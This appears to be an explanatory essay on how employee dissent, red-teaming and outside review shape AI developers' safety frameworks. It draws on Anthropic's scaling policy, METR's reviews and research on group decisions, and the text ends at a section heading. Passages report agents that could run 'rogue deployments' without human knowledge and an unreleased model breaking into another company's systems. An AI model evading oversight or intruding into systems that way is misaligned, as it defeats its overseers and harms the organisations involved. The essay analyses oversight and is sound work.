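# How internal dissent and red-teaming affect the quality of AI safety frameworks

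## What safety frameworks are and how criticism can change them

A safety framework is a standing policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if it is. These policies address catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that sabotage the company running them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes, interprets, applies and revises its own framework, so a good deal depends on who can tell the company that it has something wrong and on how it responds.

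### The parts of a framework

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023 with a collaborator who later described its original aims in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One aim was a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had declared a model with ability X unsafe without protection Y would have a reason to get Y ready in time. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

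This if-then structure determines a framework's usual contents. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or further review. Evaluations are the tests the developer uses to judge how close a model is to that threshold. Safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and measures that stop users from misusing it. Governance rules set out who makes these decisions, who checks them and who may change the framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) divide the contents slightly differently and ask companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, which most companies leave vague.

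A single threshold in a safety framework can contain several conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes two ways in which AI could cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

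Anthropic defines the doubling as fitting roughly two years of normal progress into one. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two, so a doubled rate means roughly 81-fold growth in one year. The rate must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

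For a model past this point, Anthropic plans measures including comprehensive logs of its AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports. In a risk report, a developer applies its framework to actual models and argues how large the remaining risk is. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them if other developers don't.

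A critic could challenge almost any phrase in the threshold, and small ones matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. The decision depended on the word "expect", because Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

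Frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where a group of developers voluntarily committed to publishing them. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve frameworks by 2025. Legislators have since given them more weight. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires them to supply a framework to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

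### Who criticises, and what they can find

Dissent is disagreement with a framework or its application that current or recent employees voice without being assigned to do so. Dissenters have the major advantage of access to internal information. Anthropic, for example, has committed to showing each complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance, so many people can compare what the company publishes with its internal information.

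Their objections come in two kinds, which companies may handle through different channels. A compliance complaint is a claim that the company broke one of its rules. Anthropic's formal process for these complaints lets staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The Board of Directors gets a quarterly update. A policy objection is a claim that a rule is wrong or missing. An employee who thinks the company is following a bad rule has no breach to report, but can try to persuade people or comment on a draft risk report, since Anthropic collects internal feedback and passes it to the chief executive and the Board.

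Red-teaming is assigned adversarial testing, often of a model and its safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the model's restrictions. Anthropic uses its own staff for this and also pays outsiders through a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated system meant to match or outperform the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic graded that comparison itself. A working jailbreak is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, but the rule that called for the safeguard may still be sound.

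Red-teamers can also challenge the argument that a model is safe, and can find a bad inference in it even when every test result is correct. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes teams that take an adversarial approach to the company's main safety work as a "second line of defense". One of these teams raised the possibility that the tests of Claude 3 Opus had not drawn out all of the model's capabilities, and Anthropic passed its comments to the Board.

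In external review, a body outside the company assesses the same argument and publishes its assessment. Alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run for later risk reports, the company released an internal review and an independent one by METR. Outside reviewers can reject the company's reasoning, its conclusion or both. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

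Reviewers depend on what the company shows them, and the public sees even less. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review of the August report, though METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the many redactions in a companion analysis make METR's work harder to check. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

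In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company followed its own framework. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year, limited to procedural questions such as whether it published its reports on schedule and briefed the people it had promised to brief. A company could pass such a review even if all its thresholds were in the wrong place, but the reviewer might also catch lapses that no red team would look for. Anthropic's 2024 self-assessment, though not an independent review, found lapses of this kind. According to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

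### What counts as a better framework

A framework can improve in its content, in how well staff and outside readers understand what its rules require and why, and in how faithfully the company follows them. Content means the scope of the rules, how specific they are, and what must happen when a condition is met.

The strength of a framework's content can conflict with how well a company adheres to it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for an action as large as pausing development. Such rules are weak in content, and adherence to them is close to meaningless because almost any conduct satisfies them.

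The three-day delay shows the opposite problem. Anthropic responded by clarifying how it counted the interval between evaluations and extending it from three months to six, because it said the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer testing. This made the rule easier to follow by making it less strict. That may have been a reasonable trade for better tests, but scoring companies only on whether they keep their commitments would reward those that commit to little. Writing about the 2026 rewrite of the policy, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

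### From a complaint to a change in practice

For criticism to improve a safety framework, someone has to notice a fault, say so, and reach a person with the power to act on it. Then the framework's text has to change, and after that people have to change how they work.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the document, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. An engineer who wants a change must therefore persuade at least one of those two executives. At other companies, an outsider often cannot tell whom a critic would need to persuade. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most frameworks who has the final decision or a veto, and of the twelve companies only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail.

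Failures early in this chain are not visible to the public. The document stays the same whether nobody noticed a fault, an employee noticed it but kept quiet, or an executive carefully considered the criticism and declined to act on it. The published record therefore overrepresents criticisms that led to changes.

A company's practice can also change before its written framework does. Anthropic reports that by 2024 its staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tests named in its policy with tests they considered stronger, even though on one reading the rules required a policy update first. The company later cleared up the ambiguity.

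### Telling whether the critic made the difference

Two kinds of evidence can suggest that a criticism changed a framework. A credited change is a revision that the developer attributes to the criticism. A matching change follows a criticism and fits it, but the developer does not connect the two. A credited change is stronger evidence because the company knows its own reasons, while outsiders can judge only by timing and resemblance, and a matching change might equally come from a new law, a rival's policy or an existing plan. Even so, the company's account is not impartial, because it gains from looking responsive. Neither kind of evidence shows what would have happened without the criticism. Finding that out would require something like a draft written before the criticism, or a similar company that nobody criticised.

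Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective February 24, 2026, set its threshold for automated research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic, readers then noted two areas where the language could be clearer. The threshold could mean that AI doubled either the pace of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress. The policy also had not clearly stated that Anthropic considered itself free to halt development even where the policy did not require it. On April 2, Version 3.1 clarified both points by defining the threshold as the pace of progress in capabilities and stating that the company was free to pause.

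Anthropic credits readers with prompting this change, which appears to make the policy clearer. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic also added the test about replacing its entire research staff, dropped the 2018–2024 baseline, and introduced the phrase "observe or expect". Fixing ambiguous wording does not obviously require any of these changes. On its updates page, Anthropic describes the two edits as leaving the substance largely unchanged. In the changelog attached to the policy, it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold and attributes them to "further discussion", without mentioning readers. The changelog also lists a third revision, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on risk reports, which the updates page omits unless it is one of the unspecified "smaller edits". Readers are therefore credited only with the clarification, and the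 origin of the other changes is unknown. Anthropic also does not identify the readers, who could have been its own staff or outsiders.

By July, Anthropic was rewriting the same threshold again because the April clarification had not covered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that revises a rule this often might well have fixed the February wording without any prompting. The closest thing to a visible effect on practice is the November 10 determination, which relied on the expectation clause added in April, but Anthropic has not said that any reader asked for that clause.

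## Three views of what criticism achieves

The public record rarely shows whether a critic caused a revision, so people can disagree about what happened. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause development whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and kept a narrower pledge for periods when it has a significant lead. One reader may think the company repaired a rule that had proved unworkable, while another may think it abandoned a promise as it became burdensome. A third may notice that Anthropic's executives and Board made the change themselves and that nobody outside could have stopped it.

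Each reaction fits a wider view of criticism. On the improvement view, criticism improves frameworks by adding information that their writers lacked. On the absorption view, companies invite and display criticism but make their decisions in response to commercial pressure. On the independence view, criticism can change decisions only if the critics are independent of the company and protected by law. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

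### Criticism improves frameworks

The improvement view assumes that early frameworks contain errors, which their developers accept. Google DeepMind called its first framework, from May 2024, exploratory and expected it to "evolve substantially". OpenAI (2025) describes its Preparedness Framework as "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that first attempts will have significant shortcomings because it is extremely difficult to keep the risks of the most advanced AI systems acceptably low with high confidence, and that these shortcomings will matter more as the systems become more dangerous.

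Anthropic's experience with its thresholds supports this. The company had hoped that models would cross thresholds clearly enough for it to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reports that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

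Some faults, however, are deliberate. A company that writes "as appropriate" next to a rule about pausing development probably knows the phrase is vague. Anthropic left the requirements for its highest safety levels largely undefined on purpose, hoping to fill them in later. A critic who points out a deliberate gap tells the company nothing new. Defenders of the improvement view can reply that exposing the gap makes it more embarrassing to leave open. That may be true, but the critic is then influencing the company through pressure rather than information.

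The next view is that people with different information can find errors the authors missed. Alaga and colleagues compare grading a framework to peer review in science. Their rubric has seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. One indicator is whether the company stress-tests the framework itself, for instance by imagining how it might fail or hiring outsiders to attack its main assumptions. They also want independent experts to review each framework during drafting and at every update, because even a company acting in good faith may have blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, argues more mildly that outside assessments can add independence and expertise "where appropriate", and leaves the timing and depth to developers.

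METR wants such assessments to happen periodically across the industry. In a progress report, METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole, because a review of one model can miss risks that come from how the company uses all its AI systems. In its early 2026 pilot with four developers, METR had access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model generates while working through a problem). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. If METR is right, a single review goes out of date quickly, and a review that waits for a public release may come too late for models already in use inside the company.

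Outsiders may know too little to give useful advice. Alaga and colleagues admit that their criteria do not specify which commitments a company should adopt and that graders have to make many judgment calls. They also discuss Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade again. Participants may move towards the most prominent expert's view rather than the best argument.

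Better access partly addresses this worry. METR used non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which allowed it to object to a particular inference about automated research (METR, 2026). An outside reviewer can also gather information that people in the company already have. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not told senior management.

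The last premise is that a voluntary document is easy to correct. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and five of them took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. No legislature had to vote on any of them. GovAI welcomes such revisions because it does not expect current frameworks to remain adequate as AI becomes more capable.

But if a company can easily correct a rule, it can also easily weaken it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outside critics may first see a change when it is already in force. Alaga and colleagues hope that concern for reputation will discourage companies from weakening their rules. Companies want to look responsible, so public grades might start a "race to the top" in which each tries to have the best framework.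 Anthropic counts the spread of frameworks as a success of this kind, since OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. This is decent evidence that companies copy each other when they adopt a framework, but not that reputation stops them from weakening one later.

Some outside critics have described real improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls OpenAI's 2025 version clearly better than the old one, with a more sensible structure and much more on the danger that AI systems used inside the company pursue their own goals. The same post calls the new version "totally inadequate", especially on that danger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, praises a higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin. These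 mixed assessments are consistent with the improvement view if the frameworks started out poor. It is much less clear that critics caused the improvements. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, state that the third version of its framework builds on continuing work with outside experts, but this general acknowledgment does not link any particular expert to a specific change.

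### Companies absorb criticism

Holders of the absorption view think a company can welcome all this reviewing and grading without letting it affect anything important. They reason that the company needs governments, customers and its own staff to believe it takes danger seriously, so it sets up review procedures. When following a reviewer's advice would be expensive or cause a long delay, the company follows its commercial interest instead. The people who object most strongly then leave, and the procedures continue without them.

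In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the people they depend on regard those structures as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Following them strictly would often disrupt the work, so organisations separate formal procedure from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson later argued that talk can compensate for action. An organisation facing incompatible demands may satisfy one group with what it says and another with what it does. For example, an AI developer could show regulators a strict review procedure and keep the original launch date for investors. If Brunsson is right, publishing an impressive framework could even make risky conduct easier, because it relieves the pressure to act differently.

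*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applies the idea of decoupling to technology company employees who work on AI ethics. Some of them try to reconnect policy with practice because they don't want to serve as "ceremonial props". A formal review could also become a prop if a company never went beyond the least demanding of the three compliance review designs that Homewood and colleagues describe. In that design, an accounting firm checks whether the company followed its framework, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, and a finding of noncompliance does not delay any launch.

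A gap between policy and practice does not prove bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) treats ethics washing as the failure to turn principles into regular practice, so a company that publishes principles first and puts them into practice later is not guilty of it. The gap can also arise because staff have unclear responsibilities and performance targets that leave out ethics. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) adds that employees can narrow the gap by acting on values the company had adopted only symbolically. To do this, they have to break with the usual way of working, find allies and make the alternative routine.

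By Anthropic's own account, its policy has changed what the company does at least once. To meet its standard for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. A defender of the absorption view would point out that Anthropic describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable. An inexpensive commitment is easier to keep, so what a company does about an expensive one is a better test.

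Critics of the February 2026 rewrite think Anthropic failed this test. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presents the change as part of a wider turn towards profit among AI startups. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic dropped a "veneer of safety" once it no longer served the company's interests, and that the announcement was meant "to show that they're open for business". Semafor cites an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports a similar charge against OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former researcher there, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he also welcomed the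 update.

Anthropic answers that a company can have safety reasons for responding to competition. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that rigid commitments can themselves do harm. GovAI largely accepts the argument about competition and notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

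This answer is hard to assess because Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest supported the same action. One way to separate them is to check whether Anthropic does things that only the safety argument would require. GovAI argues that if no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pushing hard for rules that bind everyone, and it thinks Anthropic's efforts fall short of this. This supports the absorption view, but only modestly, since GovAI also thinks the political climate makes such rules difficult to win.

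*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic statement of the claim that the strongest critics leave. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. His central worry was that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. When a worried safety researcher leaves an AI company, there is one fewer informed objector in every later meeting. Critics who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed government officials who became known as resident doubters, and whose colleagues learned to predict their objections and discount them.

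Hirschman also saw that the possibility of exit can make voice stronger. A manager has more reason to listen to an employee who might leave and would be hard to replace, as experienced AI safety researchers are. The threat of leaving is more likely to work when the company would rather change its decision than lose the researcher. It might change the wording of a threshold even if it would not stop a major product launch. Someone who has left can also speak more freely, as Adler did.

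The absorption view also has a weakness, because its supporters can make almost any outcome fit it. They can call a company indifferent if it rejects a criticism, and call its response a display if it accepts one. To be testable, the view has to rule something out, and the natural candidate is criticism leading a company to make a sacrifice it had not already planned.

### Critics need independence and legal protection

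Supporters of the independence view agree that companies often ignore or blunt criticism, but they blame the critic's dependence on the company. Reviewers who need the company's cooperation have a reason to be gentle, and employees who need their jobs have a reason to keep quiet. The company can promise not to exploit this dependence, but it can withdraw that promise, so supporters think the law has to guarantee access to information, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

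METR's account of its own pilot is some of the best evidence for the premise about reviewers. METR let each company redact its non-public information, and withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of that information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work relies on good relationships with the companies and acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". One reader replied that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed suggests that they were wrong. The concessions probably affected those conclusions less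 than they limited what the public could learn about each company.

Greater independence may reduce a reviewer's access to information. METR obtained the raw chains of thought because the companies agreed to cooperate, and it also won the right to publish its industry-wide findings without their approval, which earlier arrangements had not always allowed. An inspector whom the companies saw as an opponent might get only the minimum that their lawyers advised. Outside review also carries security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but they argue that banks and other sensitive industries admit outside reviewers anyway, and manage the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

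Researchers who study audits think the law can secure both independence and access. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors looked at audit systems in other industries and argued that outside auditors of AI need the law to help them get access and to protect them from retaliation. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini interviewed and surveyed people who audit AI systems. They recommended that governments require independent audits against clear standards and make companies disclose the key findings.

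Anthropic's rules for external review meet some of these demands. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

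Even so, Anthropic largely controls when a review has to happen. A full external review is mandatory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and its leadership or the Trust judges that the public report leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times. A supporter of the independence view would object that a mandatory check on Anthropic's findings shouldn't depend on what Anthropic itself concludes.

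A similar problem affects employees. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are useful, but the Board can change the document that contains them. Existing whistleblower law may not fill the gap. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who objects to a company's policy without alleging a legal violation may therefore be unprotected. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further, since it protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no rule.

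Legal force could also make companies more careful about what they write down. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. It kept a separate Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal obligations. Companies have good practical reasons to separate the documents, but doing so may leave critics with the strongest legal backing where the rules are least ambitious. Lawmakers could respond by setting a minimum standard for what frameworks contain or by requiring outside experts to judge whether a framework is adequate. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

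Legally required reviews can also become a formality. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security, and that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. They also distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risks acceptable, and a law could easily require only compliance reviews.

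### The questions that divide the views

The views lead to different expectations on six questions.

| Question | Improvement view | Absorption view | Independence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does dissent help decisions at all? | Yes. Groups that hear informed objections make fewer errors. | Rarely. Leaders hear the objections after they have made the important choice. | Yes, if dissenters can speak without risking their jobs. |
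| Do objections reach the people who decide? | Usually, once a company builds a good channel. | Yes, but leaders set aside the expensive ones. | Serious objections stall wherever managers control the channel. |
| Does review change a company's conclusions? | Sometimes, including conclusions about how large a risk is. | Reviewers win caveats and clearer wording, but the launch goes ahead. | More often when reviewers can publish freely or the law demands a response. |
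| Do revisions strengthen commitments? | On balance, yes, and companies explain the exceptions. | Procedures multiply, while promises weaken as they become costly to keep. | Mainly where the law sets a minimum. Voluntary promises drift. |
| Does public protest work? | Somewhat, when protesters bring new information or put a company's reputation at risk. | Companies make small concessions and wait for attention to fade. | Mainly when it leads regulators or courts to act. |
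| Does the critic's field matter? | Yes. People from different fields notice different faults. | Little. Companies accept cheap advice from any field. | Less than the critic's access and independence. |

All three views are compatible with frequent revisions, so the length of a changelog is little help in choosing between them. Under all three, companies will also accept corrections that require no sacrifice, such as a clearer definition. The improvement and absorption views differ over corrections that would delay a launch or require a large investment, so the most informative cases are those in which a critic asked for one. The absence of an objection is also ambiguous. It may reflect fear or indifference, but large organisations also lose information because each department sees only part of what is happening, which sociologists call structural secrecy.

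The timing of a revision can also mislead readers about its cause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then, OpenAI had determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of ability in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Critics had long been asking OpenAI for stronger rules. If the new version contains what they asked for, it will seem to support the improvement view, but the break-in might have led to the same change without them.

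Testing the independence view requires comparing similar objections from people with different degrees of protection. Researchers could compare objections made before and after a new whistleblower law takes effect, or those made by one reviewer who works for several companies on different terms. Neither comparison would fully isolate the effect of protection, because a company that gives its critics more freedom may also have been more willing to listen to them already.

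## Does dissent improve decisions? Evidence from other fields

Researchers do not appear to have run a controlled experiment on dissent about AI safety frameworks. Such an experiment would be difficult because few companies write these frameworks and nobody has a correct one to compare them with. The best evidence comes from psychology experiments on small groups, and from work teams, medical journals, NASA and nuclear regulation. It suggests that disagreement helps mostly by bringing out facts that a group already has but would not otherwise have discussed. Even a correct and well-informed objection can fail to change a decision, as happened twice at NASA.

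### How disagreement brings out scattered facts

A group can have enough information between its members to make the right choice and still get it wrong, because each member knows a different part of the evidence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile when the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, while the facts scattered among individuals favour the right one. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but 18% did when each member had only some of them.

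In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose a long-haul pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes of roughly equal importance, and each student saw six of them.

| Candidate | What each member sees | What the group knows in total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
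| C | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

All three members know candidate A's four strengths, but each knows a different two of A's six weaknesses. All three also know candidate C's three weaknesses and one of C's strengths, and each knows two more of C's strengths that the others don't. If each member subtracts the weaknesses they know from the strengths they know, A scores +2 and C scores 0. If the group combines what its members know, A scores −2 and C scores +4.

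If all three members favour A, they have little reason to bring up A's weaknesses and may agree within minutes. One group in the experiment compared preferences, saw that they matched and made its choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

Now suppose the members favour A, B and D respectively. The two who oppose A each have a reason to mention the two weaknesses they know about. A's supporter already knew of two others, and now counts six weaknesses against four strengths, for a score of −2. The supporters of B and D revise their scores in the same way. Every member now scores their original favourite below C, which is still at 0, before anyone has argued for C. Once the group examines C, members can also share its six strengths, which were scattered among them.

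The results fit this pattern, although real discussions are messier. The researchers asked students for their preferences, grouped them accordingly, and analysed 135 groups. All 19 groups in which every member had all the facts chose C. In the other groups, the facts were scattered among the members. When everyone began with the same wrong favourite, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose C. When members disagreed but all had wrong favourites, 12 of 46 (26%) did. When members disagreed and one favoured C from the start, 26 of 42 (62%) did.

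The rise from 7% to 26% is the more surprising result, because it means disagreement helped even when every dissenter was wrong. It is also the less certain one. If dissent made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time, and in an earlier study by Stasser and Titus, divided groups did worse than united ones, with 12% choosing correctly against 24%. That result is not strong counterevidence, though, because at most 15 of the study's 57 groups had the mix of preferences the experimenters intended.

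The benefit of having a member who was right is much less likely to be due to chance. But the researchers could not randomly assign students to favour C, and the few who saw C's merits from partial information may also have been better at judging candidates or arguing for them. More than a third of groups with a member who favoured C still chose wrongly.

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts rather than 54%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier hidden-profile studies in which groups discussed more and chose no better, so extra talk is probably not enough to improve decisions. Their divided groups also spent a smaller share of the discussion repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's favourite. Most of the divided groups' advantage came from discussing C more.

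A group still has to put the facts together after its members have shared them. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, ran an experiment with 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. Dissent helped groups distinguish different perspectives, but it was recapitulating the discussion step by step that helped them connect those perspectives. A framework team could easily collect a long list of objections without working out how they relate to each other.

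### Assigned and sincere dissent

A company that wants disagreement might assign someone to disagree. A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for an alternative plan. Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on both techniques in a 1990 meta-analysis, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite as evidence that the techniques improve group decisions. They add that the techniques also structure the discussion, and the structure might be what helps.

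The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-authors tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent in two experiments published in 2001. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award in a personal injury case. The messages they saw were preprogrammed. Everyone favoured a low award, except that in some groups one apparent member argued for a high one. Participants saw the same arguments from this person, but learned either that the person believed them or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

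Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. If this happens in companies, assigned criticism could make managers more confident in a bad plan.

In the other experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the researchers varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the view she had been asked to argue. Even then, participants did not propose more or better solutions. They did so only when the dissenter was sincere and had not been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's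 mind.

This comparison is clean, but it leaves out much of what a red team does. Nemeth's team kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of sincerity. A red team is supposed to find new arguments and evidence, and a working jailbreak damages a safety claim just as much if the person who found it was insincere. Nemeth's team also counted thoughts and solutions and did not check whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that, in this line of research, creative solutions may not be better ones.

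Evidence from working adults is consistent with Nemeth's results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed three-person groups from 201 employees and managers. Some groups agreed from the start, and others contained a minority that really disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. People tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this. The experiment examined how people look for information, so it doesn't directly show whether dissent improves the final decision.

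Authentic and contrived dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that both disagreed at the outset and used a devil's advocate showed less of this tendency. One plausible explanation is that the procedure gave people who already had doubts an occasion to raise them.

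Assigned dissent may also work better when it is more serious than a brief performance. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an exercise in which someone spends several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. She considers this about as close to sincere dissent as an organisation can get without a real dissenter. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but it offers some hope for standing teams like the one at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety work, because their members have time to become convinced by what they find.

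### Teams and journals at work

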